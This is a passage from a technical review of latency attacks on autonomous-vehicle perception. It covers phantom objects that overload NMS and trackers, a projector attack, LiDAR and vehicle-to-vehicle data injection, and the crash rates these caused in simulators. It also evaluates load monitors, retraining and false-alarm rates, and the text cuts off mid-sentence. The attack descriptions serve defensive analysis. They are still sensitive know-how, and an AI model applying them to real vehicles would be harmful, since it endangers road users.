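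A physical attack may also be unable to produce some of the phantoms. Wang and colleagues observed that phantoms appeared first in the letterbox area, the plain bars that software adds to make a wide image square. Malware on the vehicle's computer could alter those bars, but a sticker or projector could not.

### Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested published attacks on different computers and detectors and concluded that the attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. According to Gu and colleagues, the tests covered four attacks, including Overload and Phantom Sponges, and 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and universal perturbations failed even when moved from one collection of driving images to another.

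Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that the attacks cannot exceed latency budgets of 100 to 500 ms when NMS runs on a GPU. The Underload measurements only partly conflict with this. Under attack, the Orin NX takes 87.7 ms, which is far over the frame budget at 30 frames per second but within a budget of 100 ms. The Xavier NX exceeds 100 ms, but it is an older and slower board. Monteuuis and colleagues also based their conclusion on timing NMS on artificial boxes and comparing the results with the budgets, not on running each attack on each computer.

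A rise in latency from 19 to 88 ms is a useful signal for a monitor even if it does not exceed any time budget. The attack's failure to transfer between detectors matters more, because an attacker has to know exactly which detector the vehicle runs. An image built for a different one would probably cause no delay for the monitor to detect.

### The largest number of boxes that fits the frame budget

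Wang and colleagues divide the NMS time into a calculation part and a transfer part. Together, these have to fit into the time that the network leaves free:

αC²/S + βC/B < T − T_backbone.

C is the number of candidate boxes, S is how fast the GPU calculates overlaps, and B is the bandwidth between GPU and CPU. T is the frame budget and T_backbone is the network's own running time. The constants α and β come from measurements on the computer in question.

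To find the largest safe C, write R for the free time T − T_backbone and set both sides equal. This gives the quadratic equation (α/S)C² + (β/B)C − R = 0, and its positive solution is

C_max = (S/2α) · [√(β²/B² + 4αR/S) − β/B].

The closed form printed in the paper is different:

(S/2α) · √(β²/B² − 4αR/S).

The printed formula for the box limit has a minus sign under the root where there should be a plus, and it omits the final −β/B. It implies that a detector with more free time could handle fewer boxes, which makes no sense. With enough free time, the expression under the root becomes negative and the formula has no real solution. On a Jetson, where the transfer part is small, this happens with very little free time. The latencies in the table are measurements, so the error does not affect them directly, but the training procedure uses this limit to decide when to stop, so anyone repeating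 the work should use the corrected formula.

In the corrected formula, C_max is about √(RS/α) when calculation takes nearly all the time, so a GPU that is twice as fast can handle only 41% more boxes. When transfer takes most of the time, C_max is about RB/β, so doubling the bandwidth doubles the limit.

The measured delays allow a rough estimate of how many boxes each device can handle when running YOLOv5s. The estimate assumes that Overload produces 20,000 boxes, as it did for most images in the 2023 experiment, and that all the added time is spent on calculation. The Orin NX has 14.1 ms free and the attack adds 68.5 ms, so its limit is 20,000 × √(14.1/68.5), or about 9,000 boxes. The Xavier NX has only 2.5 ms free, and its limit is about 1,600 boxes. The desktop card can handle all 20,000.

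These limits show when a deadline is at risk, but a timing monitor could raise an alarm well before then. On the Orin NX, under the same assumptions, 5,000 boxes would add about 4.3 ms to the time per frame, a 22% increase.

### Where the time goes and what happens to GPU utilisation

Wang and colleagues profiled NMS on different computers and found that the bottleneck depends on the hardware. On the two Jetson boards, GPU calculations took up a growing share of the time as the number of boxes increased. On the desktop and laptop GPUs, moving data between GPU and CPU took the most time, because these chips have more cores and finish the calculations quickly. They conclude that small devices need more GPU cores to withstand such attacks. However, core count explains only part of the difference between the boards, because the Orin NX has 2.7 times as many cores as the Xavier NX but its added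 delay is 5.7 times shorter.

GPU utilisation depends on this bottleneck as well as on the frame rate. As a simplified example, suppose the GPU is busy for all of the 19.2 ms that the Orin NX takes to process a clean frame. At 30 frames per second, utilisation is then 58%. Under attack, each frame takes 87.7 ms, and the computer starts the next frame as soon as it finishes the last.

| Share of the added time that keeps the GPU busy | GPU utilisation |
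|---|---|
| Clean, no added time | 58% |
| All of it | 100% |
| 46% | 58% |
| None | 22% |

If GPU calculations make up most of the added work, as the profiling suggests for a Jetson, GPU utilisation should rise towards 100%. If the CPU does most of it, utilisation falls. Between these cases, when the GPU is busy for about 46% of the added time, utilisation does not change, even though each frame takes more than four times as long.

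The desktop card behaves differently because it still finishes every frame in time. Its clean utilisation is at most 6.3/33.3, or 19%. If the attack only adds copying and CPU work, the GPU still does the same 6.3 ms of calculation 30 times a second, so utilisation stays at 19% unless the frame rate drops.

A utilisation monitor would therefore have to flag both rises and falls, and would still miss some attacks. A timer that includes NMS does not have this problem. None of these experiments reported utilisation during an attack, so the figures above are only calculations.

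### How much memory NMS needs under attack

A GPU can calculate all the overlaps at once and store one bit per pair to record whether the two boxes overlap too much. For 25,200 boxes, the bits take 25,200²/8 bytes, or about 79 MB.

This figure matches the code in Debian's *nms_kernel.cu*, a copy of torchvision's GPU code, which packs the bits into 64-bit words. Each of the 25,200 boxes needs 394 words of 8 bytes, so the table takes 25,200 × 394 × 8 = 79,430,400 bytes. The table takes 1,616 bytes for a clean frame with 101 boxes.

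That is a very large relative increase, but 79 MB is only about 0.5% of the memory on a 16 GB board. PyTorch also keeps its memory blocks for reuse, so the reading would rise at most once, at the first attacked frame.

The torchvision code then copies the whole table to the CPU, which selects the boxes to keep. At 10 gigabytes per second, copying 79 MB takes about 8 ms, so the transfer could become the bottleneck on a fast desktop card. On a Jetson, the GPU and CPU share physical memory, so the copy would briefly use another 79 MB of it.

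In their timing model, Wang and colleagues assume that the transferred data grow in proportion to C, but the copied table grows with C². For this code, both parts of the model should be quadratic in C. The limit then becomes √(R/(α/S + γ/B)), where γ is the amount of data copied per pair of boxes (one eighth of a byte).

Other software avoids the large copy. Gemfury's *nms cuda*, code from the image library MMCV, builds the same table but selects the boxes on the GPU. It does this with a single group of threads, which uses a small part of the chip but counts as full activity in nvidia-smi. With this code, utilisation would probably rise even on a desktop card. Switching to a different NMS library can therefore change whether utilisation rises or falls.

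### Retraining the detector

Underload is a form of adversarial training. During retraining, Wang and colleagues add perturbations that raise the detector's objectness score, its estimate of how likely a region is to contain any object. These perturbations closely resemble those used in latency attacks. A mask keeps them off real objects and concentrates them on the background, where most phantom objects appear and where a smaller change can create one.

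The retrained detector hardly slows down under attack. On the Orin NX, YOLOv5s takes 20.0 ms for a clean image and 19.9 ms for an attacked one, which took 87.7 ms before retraining. On the Xavier NX, retraining cuts the time for an attacked image from 418.5 ms to 31.0 ms.

The cost in accuracy depends on the images. For YOLOv5s, Wang and colleagues emphasise a drop of 4.4 points on everyday photos, but on the Berkeley driving images the drop is much larger:

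| YOLOv5s on driving images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| Retrained | 34.6 | 26.5 |

A manufacturer would hesitate to give up almost a third of the detector's normal accuracy. The researchers note that objects in these images are small, which leaves a lot of background for the attack to use.

Retraining the detector in this way removes the slowdown, but it also removes the signal that a load monitor would rely on. The attack still reduces accuracy on driving images from 34.6 to 26.5, and a manufacturer can't rely on a timing monitor to catch the remaining errors.

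### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and do not need NMS. DETR, for example, always produces a fixed number of predictions, such as 100. Wang and colleagues tested DETR and its faster successor RT-DETR on images containing up to 100 copies of one object in a grid. On the Orin NX and the desktop card, the running time barely changed as the number of copies grew. The test used ordinary objects and did not include an attack, and Wang and colleagues called the results preliminary.

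In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations for RT-DETR and two recent YOLO versions without NMS, and measured their effect on a Jetson AGX Orin. Each detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal. But the attack still produced phantom objects, which slowed the tracker running on the board's CPU.

Universal perturbations that changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels increased the combined time for detector and tracker by 9% to 47% with the common tracker ByteTrack, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. Changes of up to 32 levels increased the combined time for one detector 6.9-fold, and 62% of frames were late. Another tracker, OC-SORT, became 13.5 times slower overall and missed every deadline.

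The weaker attack would not show up in GPU utilisation, because the GPU does the same work on every frame and the frame rate does not change. With the stronger attack, utilisation should fall along with the frame rate. The useful readings are CPU core load and a processing time that includes the tracker.

The increase in processing time also depends on the tracker. One tested tracker spends much of its time correcting for camera movement, which it does for every image regardless of the number of objects, so its relative increase is smaller even when the added work is similar. An alarm threshold of, say, 30% above normal would therefore correspond to a different amount of added work for each tracker.

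### Pipelines with several networks

Many systems pass each detected object to another network, for example to read a number plate. A phantom object then adds much more computation than a few overlap comparisons, because it triggers a complete run of the next network. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) exploit this by finding the branch of a pipeline that needs the most computation and creating phantoms of the type sent to that branch.

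The bench tests timed five custom-built pipelines on a server with an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, so the absolute times do not apply to a vehicle. The pipelines' networks were untrained, which is acceptable for measuring computational load but makes it hard to tell how easily the attack would manipulate a trained detector.

In the traffic-monitoring pipeline, a clean frame took 45 ms. Overload increased this to 2.5 seconds and AESOP to 13.7 seconds, about 300 times as long as a clean frame. When the attacker had access only to a related detector and relied on transfer, the increase was 4.6-fold to 11.7-fold.

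The 13.7 seconds probably do not come from the branch that AESOP is meant to choose. A later comparison in the same paper gives these figures for the two branches:

| Attack on the traffic pipeline | Phantom objects per frame | Operations per frame | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person branch | 1,076 | 3,390 billion | 13.7 s |
| Car branch, AESOP's choice | 982 | 9,929 billion | 3.9 s |

The operation count reported for AESOP in the main results matches the person branch's count exactly, so the two were most likely mixed up. The comparison is still useful for judging a monitor, because the car attack causes almost three times as much computation but less than a third of the delay. Li and colleagues explain that the person branch makes many small calls, which run mostly one after another and each need some CPU work, while the car branch's larger calls keep the GPU busy. If they are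 right, the attack with the longer delay would probably have the lower GPU utilisation.

An attack can increase computation while reducing delay, or the reverse. A pipeline that generates missing-child alerts ends in a large language model, which accounts for most of the running time. Phantom Sponges increased the computation in this pipeline 23-fold, but the total time fell from 5.0 to 3.7 seconds. In a smart-home pipeline that also ends in a language model, the same attack reduced the computation by 27% and increased the time by 18%. A single timer for the whole pipeline can therefore miss a large overload in one stage.

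Li and colleagues also tested a version of the traffic pipeline with fully trained networks and RT-DETR, a detector that does not use NMS. The attack still slowed the rest of the pipeline. Ten clean images took 17 seconds in total and led to 6 runs of the plate reader, while ten attacked images took 30 minutes and led to 9,315 runs. That is more than 900 runs per image, although RT-DETR normally outputs at most 300 boxes. Each box may have triggered several runs, or the detector may have used a different setting.

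Queues between the networks also affect how the attack shows up in measurements. When Li and colleagues limited each queue to 100 items and processed images in batches of 16, the ten attacked images took only 28 seconds, compared with 17 seconds without the attack, because the pipeline discarded 9,011 plate-reading requests, almost 97% of the total. It discarded none without the attack, so a counter of discarded requests would reveal the attack more clearly than a timer.

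## Driving tests: how quickly slowed perception leads to a crash

The bench tests measured how late each result was, but not how the delay would affect a car's driving. Researchers have studied that in driving simulators, where the strongest attacks delayed each frame by about a second and made the car crash in more than 90% of runs. Weaker attacks caused fewer crashes or none. Nobody in these studies drove a real automated car under a live latency attack.

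*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks camera detection and tracking together by changing the images digitally. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by much the same group, uses a projector instead. *SlowLiDAR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) alters LiDAR data, and *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacks cars that share sensor data by radio.

| Attack | How it reached the input | Where the researchers timed it | Driving simulation |
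|---|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Digital changes to recorded images | Desktop graphics cards | Yes, with an injected delay |
| SlowPerception | Projector in a car park | Desktop graphics cards, using video of the scene | Yes, with an injected delay |
| SlowLiDAR | Digital changes to recorded LiDAR data | Desktop processor and graphics cards | None |
| CP-Freezer | Altered data in a message from another car | A test vehicle's computer, fed recorded data, and other graphics cards | None |

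None of the four papers describes a watchdog (a timer that reacts when a result is late) or a fallback driving mode in the systems tested. The crash rates therefore apply to a car that keeps driving on old information. Gu and colleagues point out that a car that stops safely when a result is late would lose availability instead of colliding.

### Filling the tracker

A tracker keeps a lost object for R frames, and SlowTrack exploits this. The attack divides the image into regions and creates phantom objects in one region at a time. These match no existing track, so the tracker opens new tracks while the old ones stay in memory. The attack shows the first region's phantoms again before R frames have passed, which stops the tracker from deleting their tracks. If the detector reports at most D objects per frame, the tracker can end up with about R × D tracks.

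The load therefore builds up over time. If R is 30 and the tracker opens a track after one sighting, the attack needs about 30 frames, or one second of normal video, to reach its peak. A monitor that records the tracking time or the number of tracks could detect the rise before then.

Ma and colleagues tested four trackers on three graphics cards with two video collections. On average, processing time rose by 28.4 times its clean value, so an attacked frame took 29.4 times as long as a clean one. The time for the tracking stage alone rose by 453.8 times its clean value. Tracking is normally a small part of the work. The total increase equals the tracking increase multiplied by tracking's share of the clean time, which puts that share at about 6%.

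The slowdown was much smaller on a vehicle-class computer. Gu and colleagues report a later test of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, in which the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 ms. The total time per frame increased by 3.5 times its clean value, which implies a rise from roughly 40 ms to 175 ms.

### Crashes with an injected delay

For the driving tests, Ma and colleagues used Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and the other took place at a junction with stop signs. With SlowTrack the car crashed in 76 of 80 runs, or 95%, and it never crashed without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives the rate as 70%, but its table of results supports 95%.)

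The researchers modelled the delay from their bench measurements and injected it into the driving system without giving the simulated car any attacked images, so the phantom objects could not affect the driving. The resulting crash rate could be too high, because a car that detects hundreds of phantoms may brake. The group's later paper gives such braking as a reason to keep phantoms out of the tracker's output. The rate could also be too low, because a real car would probably have lost track of the vehicles around it. In the Jetson test, SlowTrack cut a standard tracking score from 57 to 1, where 100 is perfect.

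The published results also make it hard to tell how long a delay must be to cause a crash. This table lists the average time per frame on an RTX 2080 Ti and the crash rate over both scenarios. It also covers Phantom Sponges and Overload, which target only the detector.

| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 0.20 s, 15% | 0.41 s, 35% | 1.08 s, 95% |
| FairMOT | 0.36 s, 20% | 0.91 s, 40% | 1.73 s, 100% |
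| ByteTrack | 0.19 s, 0% | 0.43 s, 40% | 0.62 s, 85% |
| BoT-SORT | 2.46 s, 45% | 3.20 s, 50% | 4.10 s, 100% |

For each tracker, longer delays go with more crashes. This pattern does not hold across trackers: a car averaging 3.2 seconds per frame crashed in half of its runs, while one averaging 0.62 seconds crashed in 85%. The injected delays were probably not these averages. According to the paper, the delay model came from the SORT measurements, and it is unclear how that applies to the other three rows.

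### A projector in a car park

Ma and colleagues carried out their attack with a projector that costs about $500, and they suggest that an attacker could mount one on a nearby car or a drone. The projector plays a short loop of patterns that produce phantom boxes, some wide and some tall. Boxes of different shapes match each other poorly, so the tracker keeps opening new tracks.

The researchers projected the patterns in a car park, filmed them from the viewpoint of a car making a U-turn or a left turn, and ran the videos through detection and tracking on three computers. Each frame took 2.5 seconds to process on average, from 0.8 seconds with the fastest combination of tracker and computer to 5.7 seconds with the slowest. NMS took about 2 ms of this, and tracking took nearly all the rest.

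They again injected a delay into simulators, because attacking an actual automated car would have been expensive and dangerous. This time they used the delay measured with OC-SORT, the least affected tracker. That delay averages about 0.94 seconds in their timing table. They did ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (11 to 16 m/s).

The car collided with a vehicle changing lanes in 28 of 30 runs (93%) and drove past a stop sign in all 30 runs of a second scenario. The paper's headline figure of 97% is the average of these two rates, but the survey by Gu and colleagues wrongly describes it as a collision rate.

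Phantom Sponges and SlowTrack, projected in the same way, caused no collisions in the lane-change scenario, but SlowTrack made the car miss the stop sign in 2 of 10 runs at 35 mph. The paper gives the attacks' delays as about 0.3 seconds, though with OC-SORT they averaged only 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. So in the lane-change scenario, the delay needed to cause a crash is between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds at most of the tested speeds.

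The projector needs suitable surfaces and fairly dim surroundings, and the attacker needs to know the detector. In tests on recorded driving images, patterns made for YOLOv5 had almost no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but patterns optimised for all three detectors together slowed them all to between 3 and 7 seconds per frame.

Gu and colleagues list another projector attack, DetStorm, with delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The Groundswell paper also proposes using a projector or a sticker on the camera lens, but tests its attack only on digital images.

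### LiDAR data and messages between cars

The other two attacks produced long delays in bench tests, but their effect on driving is unknown. Liu and colleagues moved the points in recorded LiDAR data or added up to 3% more points. They assumed the attacker can change the data after the sensor has taken its measurements. They also checked that the attack still works despite small measurement errors and tried restricting it to directions in which a LiDAR fires its lasers, but they did not attack a physical sensor.

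Total processing time rose by between 1.75 and 327 times its clean value, depending on the detector, the computer and the type of attack. For PointPillars, a detector used by the open-source driving system Autoware, it rose by only 1.9 to 3.1 times.

These ratios depend on the hardware. When the attack moved points, the detector PIXOR's total time rose 65-fold on an RTX 3070 Ti but only 4.9-fold on a desktop CPU, although NMS slowed more on the CPU. By the f × r formula, NMS takes about 82% of the clean time on the graphics card and 3% on the CPU, where the network is much slower. Liu and colleagues published ratios rather than times in seconds, so readers cannot convert their results into distances on the road.

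In the CP-Freezer attack, the victim's car combines its own processed LiDAR data with data from other cars. The attacker controls one of those cars and alters the data it sends so that the victim's detector proposes far too many boxes.

The abstract reports a slowdown of over 90 times, more than 3 seconds per frame and a 100% success rate. All three hold together for only one of the four tested methods of combining the data:

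| Method | Clean frame | Attacked frame | Frames over 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | 0.050 s | 4.08 s | 100% |
| AttFusion | 0.039 s | 2.98 s | 99.6% |
| Where2comm | 0.051 s | 2.25 s | 96.9% |
| V2VAM | 0.042 s | 1.01 s | 15.3% |

Wang and colleagues measured these times on the computer of a real test vehicle, but they loaded it with data recorded in a simulator and did not drive the vehicle. "Success" means that a frame took more than 1.5 seconds to process, a limit that comes from research on the time left before a collision.

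Falling back to the car's own sensors could make a large difference. Wang and colleagues note that a victim does this if an attacker jams the radio, so it can still perceive its surroundings, but over a shorter range. A car might be able to do the same when the combined result is late, but they did not test this.

### How far the car travels before an alarm

For example, a car might be travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a camera that delivers a frame every 33.3 ms. To avoid false alarms, its monitor responds only after three slow frames in a row.

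| Time per frame | Distance during one frame | Distance until three slow frames have finished |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 500 ms | 7.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 3 s | 45 m | 135 m |

A monitor that measures each frame only after it finishes responds more slowly to stronger attacks. A timer that checks every 33.3 ms for a new result avoids this problem. Even if a frame takes 3 seconds, the timer counts three missing results within 100 ms, in which the car travels 1.5 m. Monitoring GPU utilisation averaged over one second would be much slower, since three readings take 3 seconds, in which the car travels 45 m.

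The time available to detect an attack depends on the road ahead. Suppose an obstacle comes into view 40 m away just as the attack starts. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m to stop, which leaves 21.25 m, or about 1.4 seconds, before it has to start braking. A monitor that waits for three finished frames is soon enough at 100 ms per frame (0.3 seconds) but slightly too late at 500 ms per frame (1.5 seconds).

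With 500 ms frames, however, the car might not need the alarm. In the worst case the obstacle appears just after a frame has begun, so the computer has to finish that frame and process the next one. This takes up to 1 second, which still leaves the car time to stop. In this example a crash becomes possible at about 0.7 seconds per frame, or about 0.5 seconds if the tracker has to detect the obstacle twice before reporting it. The projector simulations fit this range, although they involved a moving car.

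The monitor therefore matters most for delays above roughly half a second. These delays are easy to measure, but raising the alarm before the slow frame ends is hard.

### Defences in these studies

None of the four studies tested a load monitor. Ma and colleagues left defences against SlowTrack to future work, and Liu and colleagues only varied the detector's thresholds, which reduced but did not remove the slowdown. Against the projector attack, Ma and colleagues tried filtering the images. Some filters cut the number of tracks to about 500, but an attacker who accounted for the filter could restore the overload. Ma and colleagues also suggested limiting the number of tracks but did not test this.

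ROBOSAC, a defence against false data from other cars, runs perception repeatedly to find the car sending it. Under the CP-Freezer attack, this increased the processing time per frame from 81 to 778 times the clean value, or about 14 seconds, on an RTX 4090 with AttFusion. An alarm that triggers this kind of check would add to the delay.

Gu and colleagues describe a later defence, TrackShield, which is the closest thing to a test of a load monitor. It measures how far counts inside the tracker are from their recent normal values. If they are too far off, it limits new tracks and deletes likely phantoms. It also always limits how many tracks and detections enter the matching step.

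On the Jetson AGX Orin, the full defence cut the tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.9 to 6.3 ms. The share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%, and the defence took about 1 ms per frame. The fixed limit alone cut the tracking time to 12.6 ms, so most of the improvement did not depend on detecting the attack.

TrackShield does not restore the tracker's accuracy during an attack, and its developers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The alarm threshold also affects tracking when there is no attack. At a cautious setting, the tracking score on clean video fell by about 1 point from 57. At the most sensitive setting, it fell to 15, presumably because false alarms made the defence block or delete real objects.

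## Ordinary variation in load and the false alarms it causes

A monitor raises a false alarm when ordinary driving changes the load as much as an attack would. On one full-size vehicle, the time from perception to driving decision ranged from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds without any attack. Slow frames also tend to come in groups, so waiting for several in a row before raising an alarm removes fewer false alarms than it would if they occurred independently. The most promising approach compares each frame's latency with the latency expected for that scene and clock speed, but a latency attack can distort the expected value too.

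### Latency without an attack

The vehicle measurements come from *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which ran a version of Autoware in five ten-minute runs on a vehicle with a LiDAR and seven cameras. *COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) timed Apollo in simulated traffic on a server with two desktop graphics cards. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) used a Jetson AGX Xavier, which has the same chip as one of NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for vehicles.

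| System | Mean | High values |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware on a full-size vehicle | 522 ms | 5% over 789 ms, 1% over 1,037 ms, longest 1,418 ms |
| Apollo with simulated traffic | 74 ms | Longest 203 ms |
| Lane detector LaneNet on the Jetson | 82 ms | Less than 5% over 160 ms, longest 340 ms |
| Object detector YOLOv3 on the Jetson | 173 ms | 57 ms between fastest and slowest |

The vehicle's latency had a standard deviation of 123 ms, while the Overload attack added 68.5 ms per frame to YOLOv5s on a Jetson Orin NX. A delay of that size would be hard to distinguish from normal variation by timing the whole pipeline.

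A timer around the perception stage alone would do better, because the standard deviation of that stage's latency was only 39 ms. The extreme values for this stage need some caution, because the paper gives a 99th percentile (521 ms) above the maximum (515 ms), which is impossible. Passing messages between programs, which has little to do with neural networks, took an average of 369 ms of the vehicle's 522 ms latency.

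These figures probably understate the variation on the road. All three groups fixed clock speeds or switched off some of the automatic clock control, and the group that used the Jetson also closed all other user programs.

### Crowded roads and rain

For *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) replayed nearly 300,000 LiDAR frames from real drives through Apollo on a desktop computer. Detection took longer when there were more obstacles. Apollo took about 118 ms per frame on average, while the researchers estimated 95 ms for frames with fewer than five obstacles. Between 21% and 29% of the frames had processing times that differed from the median by more than 20 ms.

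The LiDAR in these recordings delivers 20 frames per second, which is more than Apollo could process. In a sample of the data, Apollo dropped 52.7% of the frames. Autoware dropped 6.8% in a separate test with simulated traffic. A monitor that treated every dropped frame as a sign of attack would raise alarms constantly on such a system.

Pham and colleagues also built a queueing model of both systems. In the model, the detection stage was busy 100% of the time even at the usual LiDAR rate of 10 frames per second, so this figure could not rise under attack. It is not the same as GPU utilisation, because the stage includes some CPU work.

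The scene affects some types of detector more than others. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one, so their workload grows with the number of proposals. *Lotus* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that on driving images the latency of two such detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, varied by 134 and 195 ms. The latency of YOLOv5, a one-stage detector, varied by only 2.75 ms.

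A timer is much more useful for a detector like YOLOv5. The 68.5 ms that Overload added to YOLOv5s is about 25 times this normal variation, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Timing such a detector and its NMS step separately from the rest of the pipeline should therefore help keep the false-alarm rate low.

Bad weather can make processing faster. In the Jetson study by Liu and colleagues, very heavy simulated rain (200 mm per hour) reduced the mean latency of the lane detector PINet from 229 to 190 ms, because the network produced fewer possible lanes. If an engineer calibrated a monitor in such rain, normal latency in dry weather would be 20% above the expected value.

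### Heat, clock speed and power modes

Heat can slow a computer for hours. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model continuously on a Jetson AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. After 22 minutes the chip reached 98.6 °C and the GPU clock dropped by 6.7%. The CPU clock also dropped about a minute and a half later. At first this raised both of the model's latency measures 7% above normal.

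From minute 45 to minute 150, heat raised the time to the first token to 2.43 times its normal value but the time for each further token to only 1.11 times normal, so a monitor could not correct both with one factor. The clocks recovered only after a restart. A camera running at 30 frames per second would capture 189,000 frames in those 105 minutes.

The heat in the chamber was realistic. Lu and colleagues note that computers in autonomous vehicles often sit in the boot, where the air can reach 61 to 80 °C in direct sunlight.

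A GPU's clock speed can also change when the chip is not overheating. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Jetson's GPU clock varied between 816 and 1,020 MHz although the chip never exceeded 65 °C. If a detector's speed depended only on this clock, a frame that took 20 ms at the higher speed would take 25 ms at the lower one. At 30 frames per second, GPU utilisation would rise from 60% to 75%.

Many programs slow down by less than the clock does, because they also wait for memory or other parts of the computer. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (2026) describes a test on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that has no GPU suited to this work. Reducing its maximum clock speed by 25% reduced the frame rate by only about 15%. At full speed without a fan, the computer hit its temperature limit 1,823 times in 30 minutes, about once per second.

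Power modes cause similar changes by design. One setting that Lu and colleagues tested cut power by 43% but increased the time to the first token by 23% and the time for each further token by 45%. If a vehicle switched to such a mode to save energy, a monitor that did not account for the switch could flag the slowdown as an attack.

### Competing programs and start-up

Programs on the same computer slow each other down, often irregularly. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, the standard deviation of YOLOv3's latency was about 2% of the mean when it ran alone and about 15% when a second network competed with it. When three perception programs ran together and exchanged data, the longest delay was almost 4 seconds.

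Programs sometimes have to queue for the GPU. In the Apollo study by Liu and colleagues, copying data to the GPU usually took about 0.5 ms but 19 ms in the worst case.

Latency can still vary when the program that controls a classifier has a processor core to itself. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) reserved a core for the controlling program and ran five image classifiers 50,000 times each on a workstation while other programs used the disk and memory. One classifier had a median run time of 0.83 ms, but its slowest run took 98 ms longer than its fastest. For the other four, the gap was 1 to 2 ms.

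If a stall like this occurred once in every 50,000 frames, it would happen about every 28 minutes at 30 frames per second. A 98 ms stall also lasts almost three frame intervals, so a single ordinary event can make two or three successive results late.

Sinha and colleagues removed most of this variation by running the control loop on the GPU itself, which reduced the spread to less than 0.1 ms for all five classifiers. Steadier timing would make smaller attacks easier for a monitor to detect.

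Most timing studies exclude start-up. Sinha and colleagues discarded the first 5,000 runs of each test, which would be almost 3 minutes of video. Warm-up also affected the readings in Bouhlal and Brust's Jetson experiment. A monitor in a vehicle has to process these first minutes too, so it needs either a looser limit for them or a period in which it raises no alarms.

### Memory growth and software updates

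Memory use can rise slowly for reasons unrelated to the input. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) includes a 36-hour test of a PyTorch server receiving only one request every 20 seconds. The program's occupied main memory grew by about 20 MB, and its reserved address space grew by several gigabytes. The paper's hourly rates and totals do not agree, so only the upward direction is reliable. In *Joint Optimization of Storage and Loading for High-Performance 3D Point Cloud Data* (2026), memory use rose in steps as a standard framework repeatedly loaded the same driving data.

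Neither test shows how GPU memory behaves in a vehicle, but gradual growth like this would eventually push a program over any fixed memory limit. A monitor that instead looked for a sudden rise within a few seconds would avoid most alarms from slow growth, but not those from the steps.

A software update can change the normal latency overnight:

- *Trailblazer-F* (2026) describes a faster way to run a driving model on a vehicle's Jetson AGX Orin. It reduced the mean latency from 1,710 to 870 ms.
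- In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025), a different order of running tasks reduced the worst latency in an Autoware benchmark by 63%, to less than 25 ms.
- The researchers who timed Autoware on the full-size vehicle estimated that a faster way of passing messages would save 232 ms on average.

An update that slows the software could cause false alarms in every car of a fleet on the same day. If an update speeds the software up, the change is less noticeable, but the alarm limit is left too high. On the full-size vehicle, the faster messages would lower the mean latency to about 290 ms. If the manufacturer kept an alarm limit of 1,037 ms, the old 99th percentile, an attack could add almost 750 ms to a typical result without triggering an alarm.

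### From frames to alarms per hour

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 frames per hour. If a monitor checks every frame and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it raises 1,080 false alarms per hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, it can flag only one in 108 million clean frames.

Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving would be noticeable in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for one hour a day, they would produce 100 false alarms a day.

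Requiring several slow frames in a row before raising an alarm would greatly reduce false alarms if slow frames occurred independently. If each clean frame has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that three given frames in a row all exceed it is 0.01³, or one in a million. The 1,080 false alarms per hour would then fall to about 0.1, or roughly one every nine hours. Requiring four frames would bring the rate close to one per 1,000 hours and delay the alarm by only 0.1 seconds compared with a single frame.

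In practice, slow frames are not independent, because their causes last. A busy junction stays busy for many frames, and a hot chip stays slow until it cools.

Suppose 1% of frames are slow overall, but each slow frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Slow frames then come in groups of ten on average, with 108 groups per hour. The chance that a group lasts at least three frames is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Requiring three consecutive slow frames before raising an alarm therefore leaves about 87 false alarms per hour, compared with 0.1 if slow frames occurred independently.

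| Slow frames required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,080 | 108 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 87 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 79 |
| 30 | Practically none | 5 |
| 111 | Practically none | 0.001 |

The first row counts every slow frame in the independent case and every group of slow frames in the grouped case. In the grouped case, the monitor must wait for 111 slow frames in a row, or 3.7 seconds, to limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours. A car at 15 m/s covers 55 metres in that time. The 90% is only an example, and heat can keep a computer slow for far longer than in this model. Waiting reduces false alarms from brief stalls but does little about slowdowns that last longer than the wait.

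### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the quality of the monitor. For an hour of driving, Bayes' rule gives

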